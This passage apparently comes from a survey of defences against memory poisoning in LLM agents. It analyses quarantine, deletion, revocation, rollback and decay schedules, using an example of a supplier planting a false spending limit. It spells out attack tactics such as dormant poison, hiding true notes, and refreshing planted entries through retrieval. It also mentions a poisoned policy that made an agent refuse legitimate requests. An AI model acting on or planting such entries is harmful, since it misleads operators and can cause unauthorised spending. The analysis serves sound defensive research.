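A waiting period without incident is poor evidence that an entry is sound. Suppose the software hides a note for 90 days and releases it if nothing goes wrong. The assistant cannot retrieve the note during that time, so the note can do no harm even if it is poisoned. If 1% of such notes are poisoned at the start, 1% are still poisoned at the end.

A trial in which the assistant can read the note tells a little more. Let d be the probability that a poisoned note reveals itself during the trial. The chance that a note is poisoned after a quiet trial is

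π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

With π = 1% and d = 20%, this falls only to 0.8%. An attacker can also keep d near zero by writing a note that matters only for one rare request. Karunanidhi cites work by Pulipaka and colleagues on poison that lies dormant for several sessions, where the delay helps the attack escape notice.

Waiting helps if evidence from outside the memory, such as a delivery or an invoice, confirms or refutes the claim in the meantime. The finance manager can check a new bank account by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Only the manager or the official policy can confirm a spending limit, so a note about the limit should stay in quarantine until one of them does, however long that takes. TMA-NM's release rule follows the same principle.

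A summary of a quarantined note doesn't count as confirmation, and only the value that someone confirmed should be released. For example, an email may contain a correct delivery date and a false account number. If the parcel arrives on that date, only the date should be released.

### Hiding the truth through quarantine

Strict quarantine also lets an attacker do harm by getting a true note hidden. That could be enough for the supplier in the example, because if the manager's $5,000 limit disappears from retrieval, the assistant may conclude that no limit exists and place an $8,000 order without asking anyone. The raised trust weight made honest evidence from untrusted channels impossible to retrieve, and Karunanidhi describes it as a denial-of-service tool for anyone who can route genuine content through such a channel.

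Attackers can also exploit rules for resolving contradictions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) designed a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting facts. They built it to handle outdated records rather than attacks. If the manager stated the limit in March and the supplier's false figure arrives in April, the guard would probably withhold the manager's correct figure.

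When the memory system supplied no dates, the first version of the guard relied on the order of the search results and withheld the current policy instead of the old one. This raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The revised guard keeps both facts and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older.

A check on whole retrieved sets has a similar weakness. In the example from *MemShield*, the flagged set included a correct encyclopedia entry. If the software discards flagged sets, an attacker can suppress that entry by planting three obviously coordinated notes beside it.

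A developer can limit this attack by letting an entry restrict only entries from channels no more trusted than its own. The supplier's email then could not hide the manager's note. The software can also report what it withheld and why, as the guard does, so the assistant doesn't mistake a hidden rule for a missing one. If no active note gives a spending limit, the assistant should ask the director before placing any order.

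### Deleting an entry leaves its copies

Once someone has confirmed that an entry is false, deleting it may not be enough. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes deletion as a cascade, because the same claim may also be in logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and saved procedures.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested what one such copy can reveal. They gave an agent an invented secret code, had the software combine the agent's records into a summary, deleted the original record and asked one direct question. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, returned the exact code in 68% of cases, and in 64% with new kinds of codes and wording. Matching agents that had never seen the code never returned it. In a further test, when the memory held only the separate parts of a code and the rule for combining them, three small models recovered the whole code 62% to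 99% of the time.

When the software removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, no model recovered a code. This depended on tracking the sources of every summary. The exact percentages mean little for a current assistant, since the models were small and the main summaries were verbatim copies, but a stronger model should be able to read a summary at least as easily.

The same approach could check whether a false spending limit is gone. A tester would delete the note, start a new session and ask for the limit. Someone should also read the full replies. In one of the tests by Saleh and colleagues, two models gave the code in about three quarters of their replies, but the scoring program counted none of them because the code was in the wrong field. Lin and colleagues list checks after deletion among the main gaps in memory security.

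### Removing the poison without losing the truth

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MEMSECBENCH*, tested whether agents could repair their own memory. They ran the benchmark's 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, the agent met malicious content during an ordinary task. If the content reached memory, they used one copy of the store in a later task that could trigger the content and asked the agent to repair another copy. The repair request was the same in every case and didn't name the false entry.

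Malicious content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases, and 50.3% of all attacks had the intended consequence. Agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of the poisoned stores, kept all the true memories on the benchmark's list in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of the stores, the agent dealt with the false content but damaged at least one listed true memory. This test is strict because losing a single listed memory counts as a failure, but one memory can be important. For a purchasing assistant, it could be the spending limit.

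The results differed widely between combinations. With the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 88% to 93% of the stores correctly, depending on the model, while Hermes repaired only 21% to 49%. A memory system's good repair rate in one agent is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and relied mostly on a model to judge the outcome. That model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

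These losses are a reason to repair memory with code where possible. An agent that rewrites its own notes may merge or drop sound ones, whereas code can delete an exact list of entries, though someone still has to determine which entries belong on it.

### Revoked entries that still reach the agent

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. Keeping the entry helps an investigator find out what the assistant believed when it took an action such as placing an order. However, the assistant can still retrieve the entry unless the system filters out those marked invalid. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every old version for audit but leaves superseded ones out of normal retrieval.

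In a test of five memory systems, Shen and colleagues gave each one an old policy that allowed a risky action and a new policy that prohibited it. An agent then had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The old policy was the organisation's own, so it would have passed a check of its origin or signature.

None of the systems reliably handled revocation when they had to infer it from ordinary text. Cognee, langmem and Mem0 stored both the old and new policies but never recorded that the old one had ended. Zep recorded some revocations but didn't show them to the application, so the application couldn't filter by them. Graphiti made the revocation visible to the application but still returned the old policy.

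To measure the harm, they wrote the revocation marks directly and used Graphiti and Mem0, with Mem0 set to include expired entries, which it excludes by default. Both systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it first, perhaps because its wording was more absolute than the new policy's. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

Telling the models to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, since the retrieved text didn't show which policy was outdated. A filter on the chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, though it had the advantage of access to the revoked text. Excluding revoked entries before retrieval reduced it to zero. Excluding entries this way is also an easy way to hide a known poisoned entry, as long as the software marks the right record.

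The guard discussed earlier under contradictions also works on systems without usable marks, but less reliably. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. It also withheld some current facts, and it did slightly worse than no defence on Graphiti and cognee when those systems had to extract the policies from text.

### Repair with a derivation graph

Software can find the copies and summaries that came from a bad entry by following derivation histories forwards, from each source to whatever the system made from it. These links form a derivation graph. The system should withdraw the bad entry and everything derived from it, directly or through other items.

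*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every affected item before attempting any repair. It then tries to rebuild each derived item from sound material, tests the new version and releases it only if it and every rebuilt item it depends on have passed. This keeps a repaired summary from drawing on a procedure that is still wrong. Skipping the initial withdrawal roughly halves the repair time but leaves every affected item in use until the repair is finished.

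Six existing memory systems without such a procedure left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items usable after a deletion, correction or interface change. With a complete graph, the new procedure left none usable. It made only the repairs that were worth the resources they required, and recovered at least 91% of what repairing everything would have, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

Much of the derived material was still lost. After a deletion, the software could restore only 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other, because many needed the deleted source. After a correction, which supplies a replacement, it could restore 45.1% and 33.1%. Replacing the false $9,000 limit with the confirmed $5,000 limit is therefore better than only deleting it, because the software can then rebuild summaries and routines that need a limit.

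The graph has to be nearly complete. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items remained usable, and at 5% the figure was 61.8%. One missing link can hide everything beyond it. In a single chain of 20 links, each with a 1% chance of being absent, the chance that the software fails to reach the last item is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A system that ignores links below a strength threshold, as MemLineage does, could lose many more of them. *Always-On Agents* notes that summaries that discard their sources also destroy the links a later deletion would need.

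Withdrawing everything can also remove facts that have other support. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources of each shared item and deletes the item only when none remain. *Stashbird* (2026) likewise keeps a fact if another recorded episode supports it. It excludes affected summaries from retrieval until it has written new ones.

Keeping an entry while any source still supports it is sensible for an ordinary deletion request, but risky after an attack. If a supplier stated a false limit in both an email and a document, deleting the email leaves the document as support, so the false limit stays. The software should remove all entries from the compromised source before it counts the remaining support. It should also rebuild any summary that drew on both compromised and sound sources, because the old summary can still contain the false limit.

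### What rollback costs

If the graph is incomplete, the administrator can restore a snapshot, which is a full copy of the store from an earlier date. This method is cruder, but restoring a snapshot from before the attack removes the poisoned entry and everything derived from it, including items with no recorded link to it. The administrator has to know when the first poisoned entry arrived, which is difficult to determine if the entry was dormant.

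Suppose the assistant writes 40 notes a day, an attacker plants a false limit on 12 March, and the finance manager discovers it on 14 May. Restoring the store from a backup made just before the attack discards 63 days of work, or about 2,520 notes, to remove what may be only a few bad ones. The discarded notes may include a delivery date, a changed price, or a cancellation that the assistant still needs to respect.

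The company can recover most of this if it keeps the original messages and tool results. The software restores the snapshot, leaves out the attacker's material and processes the other sessions again. The company then pays for 63 days of summarising a second time, and the new notes may differ from the old ones because a language model doesn't always write the same summary. The replay must also leave out any assistant replies that the false limit influenced, because they could reintroduce it.

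Using the derivation graph first reduces the work, because only the sessions in which the assistant retrieved the poisoned entry or something derived from it need to be replayed. This requires a log of every retrieval as well as every write. The log would also show which orders the assistant placed after reading the false limit. Restoring the memory doesn't cancel those orders or return any money, so the finance manager has to deal with them separately.

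## Forgetting schedules

Deletion and rollback can begin only after someone has noticed a false entry. Under a forgetting schedule, the software lowers an entry's weight or deletes it as time passes, whatever the entry contains, so a false spending limit would eventually lose its influence even if nobody noticed it. But the true limit ages too, and it's usually older than the false one.

### Four kinds of schedule

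Let a be an entry's age and w(a) its remaining weight, starting from 1.

- Sliding window: w(a) is 1 until the entry reaches a fixed age W, and 0 afterwards.
- Exponential decay: w(a) = 2^(−a/h), where h is the half-life, the time in which an entry loses half its weight.
- Weibull decay: w(a) = exp(−(a/η)^κ), where η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the curve. With κ = 1 this is exponential decay. With κ below 1 the entry fades quickly at first and slowly later, and with κ above 1 the reverse.
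- Decay that retrieval resets: the clock restarts whenever the agent retrieves the entry, or each retrieval restores some of the lost weight.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe a memory system that combines the last two. An entry written at time τ has the strength

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λ(t − τ)^β)

with time in days. This is Weibull decay with β as the shape. FadeMem sets β to 0.8 in a long-term layer for important entries and to 1.2 in a short-term layer for the rest. The decay rate is λ = 0.1 · exp(−μI), where I is an importance score based on relevance, recency and how often the agent uses the entry, and μ sets how much importance counts. The half-life is (ln 2 / λ)^(1/β). At zero importance, that gives 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 in the short-term one, and important entries last longer.

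The shape matters most for old entries:

| Schedule | Weight after one half-life | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FadeMem long-term layer (β = 0.8) | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Exponential | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| FadeMem short-term layer (β = 1.2) | 50% | 20% | 3% |

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) use the standard Weibull formula in SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), a design they propose but have not built. They measure age from an entry's last successful retrieval, not from when it was written. The agent may read an entry only while w(a) is at or above a freshness threshold.

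### Outdated entries and planted entries

Most forgetting schedules exist to keep memory relevant. An old delivery address or price is less likely to be correct than a new one, and thousands of stale notes crowd out useful ones. Age is reasonable evidence that an entry is outdated, but it helps very little in detecting planted entries, which can be a day old or a year old. SSGM largely handles the two problems separately, using decay for outdated facts, and write filtering and origin checks for poisoning.

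The published results on forgetting mostly concern relevance. In a simulation of 30 days of use, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as a user's preferences and constraints, with 55% of the storage. Mem0, which deleted nothing in that test, retained 78.4%. FadeMem did better than the alternatives but still lost nearly one critical fact in five. Wei and colleagues did not test FadeMem against attacks.

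Forgetting is riskier for facts that come up only once. In *MemArchitect*, Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026) compared their forgetting system with MemOS, which keeps all its logs. With Llama-3.1-8B, MemArchitect answered 27.1% of questions about times and dates correctly, against 72.0% for MemOS. They attribute the lower score to the pruning of facts that nobody repeated. MemArchitect did better than MemOS on questions that combined several facts (40.1% against 36.0%) and on open-ended ones (56.3% against 45.0%). The systems differ in other ways too, so decay may not explain the whole gap. Still, a spending limit that the finance manager stated only once could be lost this way.

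### Steady writing

Suppose every entry decays by the same rule. If honest sources write T entries a month about some question and an attacker writes F, and both have done so for a long time, the attacker's share of the total weight is

F · A / (F · A + T · A) = F / (F + T)

where A is the sum of w over all ages. A cancels, so the half-life makes no difference. An attacker who writes one note for every four true ones has 20% of the weight whether notes last a week or a decade.

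The half-life matters while the attack is new. If honest sources and the attacker each write one note a month, and the attacker began two months ago, the attacker has 33% of the weight with a half-life of two months but only 10% with a half-life of twelve. A shorter half-life brings the attacker to its eventual 50% share sooner because the true notes from before the attack lose weight faster.

### A burst of false entries

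Now suppose the attacker plants b notes at once and then stops. Honest sources write r notes a month, and treating these as spread evenly over time, their total weight stays at rh / ln 2, or about 1.44rh. After t months, the planted share is

b · 2^(−t/h) / (b · 2^(−t/h) + rh / ln 2)

Solving for the time at which the share falls below some level s gives

t = h · log₂( b · ln 2 · (1 − s) / (r · h · s) )

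and a negative result means that the share was below s from the start. Take the purchasing assistant with one true note a month about the price of a laptop and a burst of three false ones.

| Schedule | Planted share at first | Months until below 10% | Months until below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 2 months | 51% | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Half-life of 6 months | 26% | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Half-life of 12 months | 15% | 7.7 | 20.6 |
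| Three-month window | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Twelve-month window | 20% | 12 | 12 |
| No forgetting, after three years of true notes | 8% | 0 | 21 |

With a half-life of two months, the false notes start with half the weight, because only about three notes' worth of true evidence remains. With a half-life of twelve months, they start with 15%, but traces of them last much longer. If the company has three years of notes, keeping everything does better than the twelve-month half-life at first and about equally well later, because new true notes dilute the false ones even without decay.

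Which schedule is better depends on how the assistant uses the weights. If harm is proportional to the planted share, we can add up the share over all later months, which gives

(h / ln 2) · ln(1 + b · ln 2 / (r · h))

The total harm is equivalent to 2.1 months of full attacker control with the two-month half-life and 2.8 months with the twelve-month one. Making the half-life six times shorter therefore removes only about a quarter of the harm and moves most of the rest to the first weeks.

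If code instead takes a weighted vote, an attacker's notes decide the outcome only when they hold more than 50% of the weight. With the two-month half-life, three notes win the vote for about three days and four win it for four weeks. With the twelve-month half-life, the attacker would need 18 notes to win. An attacker who wants one large order approved needs to win only briefly, so the long half-life is safer against a burst of notes.

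### Facts that someone stated once

Suppose the finance manager stated the $5,000 limit in March and an attacker planted the $9,000 limit in May. Exponential decay multiplies both weights by the same factor each month, so their ratio never changes. With a half-life of two months, the manager's note has half the weight of the planted one, and a year later it still does. Weibull decay gradually moves the ratio closer to 1 if its shape parameter is below 1, and further from 1 if the parameter is above 1, but the older note never outweighs the newer one.

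A sliding window is worse here. With a six-month window, the manager's note disappears in September and the planted one in November. For the two months in between, the store holds only the false limit, and after that it holds none.

### When true entries become false

Even without attackers, a long memory is slow to reflect real changes. If the price of the laptop changes permanently, the old notes become misleading. Under exponential decay with steady writing, notes written since the change hold a share of 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the total weight after t months, where h is the half-life in months, so they reach half the weight after one half-life. The assistant therefore takes two months to switch to the new price with a two-month half-life, and a year with a one-year half-life.

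The same half-life h also determines how large a burst of false notes the memory can withstand, since an attacker needs more than 1.44rh notes for a majority. This threshold and the delay in accepting a real change are both proportional to h. With one true note a month, each extra month of delay raises the number of false notes an attacker needs by 1.44. No choice of half-life improves one without worsening the other, because the rule uses only dates and so cannot distinguish a real price change from a burst of lies. Similarly, Lam and colleagues note that filters that reject whatever contradicts established memory could also reject a user's new address. They regard telling drift from a genuine update as an open problem.

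How fast entries go out of date depends on the subject. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained a classifier to sort news headlines into categories and varied how many of the latest months it learned from. Going from one month of data to twelve lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6% but raised it on travel from 52.3% to 62.3%. A single half-life for a whole store would be wrong for one of these categories, and it would be wrong in the same way for a purchasing assistant that stores both spot prices and approvers' names.

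MemArchitect adjusts decay to the type of question. It multiplies an entry's similarity score by R^λ, where R falls as the entry fades, and sets λ to 0 for questions of fact and 1 for reasoning about the current situation. Age therefore has no effect on ranking for questions of fact. This keeps an old spending limit from losing rank to a newer false entry because of its age, but it also keeps an outdated limit from losing rank. For company rules, explicit replacement by someone with authority over the rule seems better than any half-life, because a rule stays fully valid until it ends.

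### Entries that stay fresh through use

Schedules that retrieval resets make the problem worse in one respect, because attackers write entries to be retrieved. In FadeMem, each access raises an entry's strength to

v + Δv · (1 − v) · exp(−n/N)

where Δv sets the size of the boost, n counts recent accesses and N controls how quickly the boost shrinks with repeated use. Frequent access also raises the importance score, which slows decay and can move the entry to the long-term layer. In the 30-day simulation, use promoted 23% of the low-importance entries in this way. A planted note that matches a common question would qualify easily.

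Under the rule in SSGM, an entry can last forever if it keeps being retrieved. Suppose decay is exponential with a half-life of 30 days and the freshness threshold is 0.2. An entry then drops below the threshold after about 70 days without a successful retrieval, so one retrieval roughly every ten weeks preserves it. An assistant that handles orders every day would retrieve a planted note about spending limits far more often. If that note usually displaces the manager's note from the retrieved set, the manager's note is reset less often and can expire after 70 days without a retrieval. An ordinary user of the agent could also refresh the planted note on purpose by occasionally asking a question that retrieves it.

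MemArchitect gives the largest boost to entries that the agent has nearly forgotten, following a method for scheduling flashcard reviews. The fraction remaining after time t is

R = 1 / (1 + (19/9) · t/S)

where S is the entry's stability, and each successful use multiplies S by

1 + 0.5 · (11 − D) · (e^(1.5(1 − R)) − 1)

where D is a difficulty rating. With D = 5, an entry retrieved at R = 0.9 becomes about 1.5 times as stable. At R = 0.35, just above the level of 0.3 where a cleanup may delete it, it becomes about six times as stable. This makes sense for a student who recalls a hard word at the last moment. For memory, it means that a planted note that lay dormant for months becomes much more durable the first time it works.

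The remedy would be to reset the clock only when an outcome shows that the entry was right. MemArchitect instead judges whether an entry was useful by the words it shares with the agent's answer, so an assistant that repeats the false $9,000 limit would strengthen the note containing that limit. Relying on outcomes has the same limitation here as it does for track records, because outcomes can confirm a delivery date but rarely a company rule.

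### An advantage for the newest writer

If trust falls with age, whoever wrote last has the most of it. FadeMem goes further when a language model judges that a new entry contradicts an old one. It then multiplies the old entry's strength by

exp(−ρ · min(age difference / W, 1))

where W is a window in days and ρ sets the size of the penalty. The longer a rule has stood, the more a contradiction weakens it, up to the limit set by W. If ρ were 1, one false note would leave a long-standing spending limit with 37% of its strength, and three would leave it with 5%. In tests with honest contradictions, the model chose the right way to resolve them 66.2% of the time.

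The software should at least use its own clock to date entries. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests whether language models rank passages higher when artificial recent publication dates are added and nothing else is changed. If they do, an attacker can raise a note's rank by writing a recent date into it.

The health-record experiments in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* suggest how much protection older entries can give. They used the MINJA attack that swaps one patient for another. In one condition, the memory started empty. In the other, it held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, and the agent retrieved three records per question.

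| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six existing records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records mostly displaced the poisoned ones, whose injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%. With Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, so the correct examples apparently outweighed the false instruction even when the injection succeeded. The protection weakened as the agent retrieved more records. In a follow-up with four attack prompts instead of two, raising the number of retrieved records from three to ten increased the attack's success rate from 6% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% for Llama. These percentages may not carry over to other agents, because the experiment used 50 wordings of the attack on a single pair of patients, and the retriever compared spelling rather than meaning, which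 favored records that named only the targeted patient. But the six records that helped were older than the attack, so a schedule that weakens old entries would have weakened them first.

### Robustness from data older than the attack

Wang and Feizi base a guarantee on the age of data. They measure an attack by time instead of by the number of poisoned examples. An attack's earliness is how long ago it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. Their key assumption is that attackers can't backdate their data. For example, an attacker who began in May could add a million examples but couldn't date any of them to April.

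Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one classifier on each month of data and lets the latest k classifiers vote with equal weight. If the attack began at most τ months ago, it can affect only the last τ classifiers. The attack can't change the result if the winner leads every rival by at least τ votes among the older classifiers, apart from a correction for ties. With k = 24 and τ = 8, a lead of 12 votes to 3 among the 16 older classifiers would be enough.

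Wang and Feizi tested this defense on 191,939 headlines published between 2012 and 2017. With 24 monthly classifiers, its predictions for a sizeable share of the test headlines were provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly.

An agent could use the same idea for laptop prices by reducing each month's notes to one value and taking the median of the last 24 months. The three false notes would then corrupt only one of the 24 values, as would three hundred in the same month. An attacker would have to keep adding false notes for a year to control the median. A real price change would also need about a year to take effect, so the trade-off remains, but an attacker now needs more months rather than more notes. The method doesn't protect a rule that someone stated only once, because only one month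 has a value for it.

If the assistant condenses notes from March and a planted note from May into one summary, the summary may contain the attacker's claim. Dating it to March would then break the assumption that no poisoned entry is older than the attack. To keep that assumption true, a summary should carry the date of its newest source, much as it should inherit the label of its least trusted source.

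### Why robust learning needs history

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that some attacks on distributed training can't be stopped without using information from earlier rounds. In each round, many computers, called workers, each compute a correction to a shared model, and a server combines the corrections. If the server takes the median, a malicious worker can send corrections whose errors are too small to distinguish from the normal variation among honest ones. These errors all push the model in the same direction and add up over many rounds.

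Their theorem covers every method that ignores which worker sent what from one round to the next, including the median and the trimmed mean. With enough workers, there is always a problem on which such a method keeps an error of at least the order of

δσ² / μ

however long it runs. Here δ is the malicious share of workers, σ² the variance of honest corrections, and μ a measure of how sharply the problem curves around its solution.

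The remedy is to average each worker's corrections over time before combining them, a method called worker momentum. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but leaves a persistent bias in place. These averages usually give older corrections exponentially less weight, so a robust system can still forget, provided it keeps a record for each source and uses a half-life long enough for the noise to cancel.

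The supplier who always quotes 5% too much is an example of this attack. The twelve true laptop prices in the earlier example have a standard deviation of about $58, so a single quote that is $50 too high looks normal. Suppose the supplier quotes once a month and the assistant averages its quotes with weights that fall exponentially with age. With a half-life of twelve months, the average is as precise as one of about 35 equally weighted quotes. Its standard error is about $10, so the $50 excess is five standard errors and clearly visible. With a half-life of two months, the average is only as precise as one of about six quotes. Its standard error is $24, and the excess could still be due to chance.

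The proof that momentum works assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no method escapes the lower bound if the malicious workers may change every round, and they suggest registering all participants in advance. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) deals with attackers that change over time. In that setting a long history can mislead, for example by counting old misbehaviour against a worker that has become honest, so the paper's method keeps the expected history length on the order of log T over T rounds. The reverse case is more worrying for the purchasing assistant, where a supplier mailbox with a long honest record is hijacked.

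### Forgetting suspicious entries faster

A schedule can favour the truth only if poisoned entries fade faster than sound ones, which requires some way of telling them apart. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, attempt this with a system called DREAM. It gives each entry a decay rate of

λ = λ₀ · (1 + k·s) · (1 − c)

where λ₀ is the base rate, s is a suspicion score, k sets how much suspicion counts, and c measures how useful and reliable the entry has been in past tasks. DREAM periodically multiplies the weight of suspicious or little-used entries by e^(−λ), and moves the weights of useful, unsuspicious ones back towards 1.

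DREAM finds suspicious entries by adding random noise to every entry's embedding and measuring how well each one withstands it. In tests on a medical-records agent, DREAM cut the success of a trigger-based attack by over 95%. Liu and colleagues also report that it ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and used 37.7% fewer tokens.

The suspicion test is unlikely to detect plain false statements. Two of its three terms depend only on the angle between the embedding before and after the noise. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, that angle depends on chance and the embedding's length, not on what the entry says. The third term also compares the entry with the average of the whole store, and rates it more suspicious the closer it is to that average. Notes with limits of $5,000 and $9,000 would get nearly the same score because their embeddings are almost identical. The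 usefulness term also helps the attacker if a false note seems useful, since λ falls to zero as c approaches 1.

### Tests of forgetting under attack

The health-record study aimed to test whether decay lets a memory recover from poisoning on its own, as older poisoned entries lose trust, but it did not get far enough to do so. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the memory held nothing that could decay. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the defence stored 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a trust score of 1.0, so the retrieval filter, with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of them. Decay would not have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones either, because entries written at about the same time with the same score fall below the threshold together.

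Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026) report the most detailed comparison in *Weighted Memory Tree*. Their system arranges an agent's work on one task as a tree of subtasks and actions, and gives each entry a retention score. A successful action starts at 0.75 and a failed one at 0.30. When an entry is a candidate for the prompt but the model doesn't select it, its score shrinks by a factor that grows with each consecutive miss. Time alone doesn't change the score. A controller also replaces finished branches with summaries and hides branches whose priority is too low.

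The evaluation covered 100 scenarios in which 409 of 1,118 entries were poisoned. Attack success here is the share of critical reasoning steps that the poison compromised.

| Memory | Attack success | Poison still active | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in order | 99.5% | 100% | 18.3% |
| Tree without scores | 63.1% | 0.9% | 43.1% |
| Tree without the controller | 60.1% | 100% | 45.1% |
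| Full system | 41.9% | 0.9% | 57.5% |

Attack success falls from 63.1% to 41.9% when the tree has scores, so they appear to help. But the version without scores also lacks branch priorities, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to decay. The version without scores also leaves as little poison active as the full system, so the controller, not decay, removed the poison from use. The latencies in these tests are around a tenth of a millisecond or less, which is too short for a call to a language model. Unless they leave out such calls, the results probably come from a simulation.

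Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure usefulness, not truth. In their example, an unofficial web page gives a false author list. Because the lookup succeeded, the false entry starts with a score of 0.75, just as a correct one would.

Harmless interactions after an attack don't reliably weaken poisoned memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) had agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, answer up to five harmless questions before the request that triggers the attack. The attack's success rate fluctuated but did not generally decline. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a defence that writes its own security rules from past incidents. A planted incident led it to adopt a rule so broad that the agent refused legitimate requests. As harmless interactions accumulated, the success rate for legitimate requests recovered to roughly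 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and still affected the kind of request the attack targeted.

No experiment has isolated the effect of age-based decay on poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for persistent memory attacks, leaves temporal decay to future work. In the longest runs by Yang and colleagues, the harmless history averaged 48 sessions and about 500 messages, but it all came before the attack. They also didn't vary how fast entries fade. A direct test would give copies of one store the same burst of false notes and change only the half-life. Over the following simulated months, it would record the attacks that succeed and the true facts that the agent can no longer find.

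## What no memory rule can guarantee

An agent can't use a half-life to distinguish a real price change from a burst of lies, because the dates look the same in both cases. Rules based on an entry's text, the number of entries or past experience have similar limits. Each limit depends on assumptions, and an agent can avoid it only if one of them is false.

### Two worlds with the same notes

Suppose the purchasing assistant's store holds two notes on the spending limit. A note from March gives $5,000, and a note from June reports that the finance manager has raised the limit to $50,000. In one world, the manager really did raise it. In another, the limit is still $5,000, and a supplier planted the June note in the words the manager would have used. The argument runs as follows:

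- Premise: the assistant's rule reads only the stored text and the question.
- Premise: the store could hold the same text in both worlds.
- Conclusion: the rule behaves the same way in both worlds, so it can't be right in both.

Randomizing the answer doesn't avoid the problem. If the assistant answers $50,000 with probability p, p is both the rate at which it accepts the genuine update and the success rate of the forgery. An assistant that accepts 90% of genuine updates will also accept 90% of exact copies planted by an attacker. Fei and colleagues' bound on checks that see only text is a graded version of this argument for forgeries that differ slightly from genuine records.

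As Karunanidhi points out, a screen would need the true answer to detect a false one, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory.

The second premise fails when the model's general knowledge rules out one of the worlds. In Sharma's tests of SMSR on the smaller store, with 30 trials per question, a planted note succeeded 57% of the time on the deadline for reporting a data breach but only 7% of the time on the list of approved vendors. Sharma attributes the low figure to the model's general knowledge. That knowledge doesn't cover whether a particular company's limit is $5,000 or $50,000.

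The first premise fails if the assistant has an origin label or can call the manager. The assistant can also choose an action that is acceptable in both worlds. For an $8,000 order, asking the director breaks no rule under either limit and takes little of the director's time. A developer could build this in by having code apply the lowest limit in any note. An attacker could then lower the limit but never raise it, although a real increase would take effect only once someone removed the old note. There is no such safe choice with bank accounts, since paying either of two accounts may be wrong and paying neither leaves a bill unpaid.

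### A theorem about content filters

Sharma's paper on SMSR includes an impossibility theorem for filters that judge entries by their content. It has three premises:

- The filter is deterministic and decides from an entry's text and the query alone whether to admit the entry.
- For any query, there is a fluent text whose embedding is as similar to the query's as the attacker needs.
- The attacker has unlimited resources and can adapt to the filter.

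The theorem that some malicious entry always gets through is false as worded, because a filter that rejects every entry satisfies the first premise and admits nothing. The proof constructs a fluent false text close to the query. The inference that the filter must admit this text is valid only if the filter tests nothing but similarity.

Adding a usefulness condition repairs the theorem. For at least two possible answers, the filter must admit some entry that gives that answer when it is true. Suppose the limit is $5,000. By the condition, the filter would admit a certain note giving $50,000 if that were the limit. Because the filter's only inputs are the note and the question, it also admits a planted copy of that note when the limit is $5,000. This proof doesn't need the assumption about embeddings, because a copy is exactly as similar to the question as the original. The theorem doesn't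 cover a filter that admits only notes containing "$5,000", because that filter fails the condition, and it becomes useless as soon as the manager changes the limit.

Even the repaired theorem covers only admission. Whether the agent then gives the attacker's answer depends on the model and on the other notes it reads, so the theorem doesn't rule out a certificate for the agent as a whole.

Sharma excludes SMSR's random-subset vote from the theorem because the vote is random and its certificate doesn't depend on judging content. The two-worlds argument still applies to the vote, which resists a lone false note only because it ignores most lone notes, including true ones.

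Sharma concludes that defenders need a provenance record made at write time. The argument supports only the weaker claim that they need some information from outside the text, which a call to the finance manager would also provide. Louck's theorem that software must fix the origin at write time holds within a specific model of laundering. Sharma also reports that fluent policy text got past a filter based on keywords, entropy and anomalies in all 15 scenarios. That is good evidence against this filter, but it can't confirm a theorem about all filters.

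### When half the evidence is false

No rule that ignores who supplied each note can be sure of finding the truth if an attacker supplies at least half of the notes on a question and can make them look like honest ones. This limit has the same threshold as the median's breakdown point, but it applies to any kind of answer.

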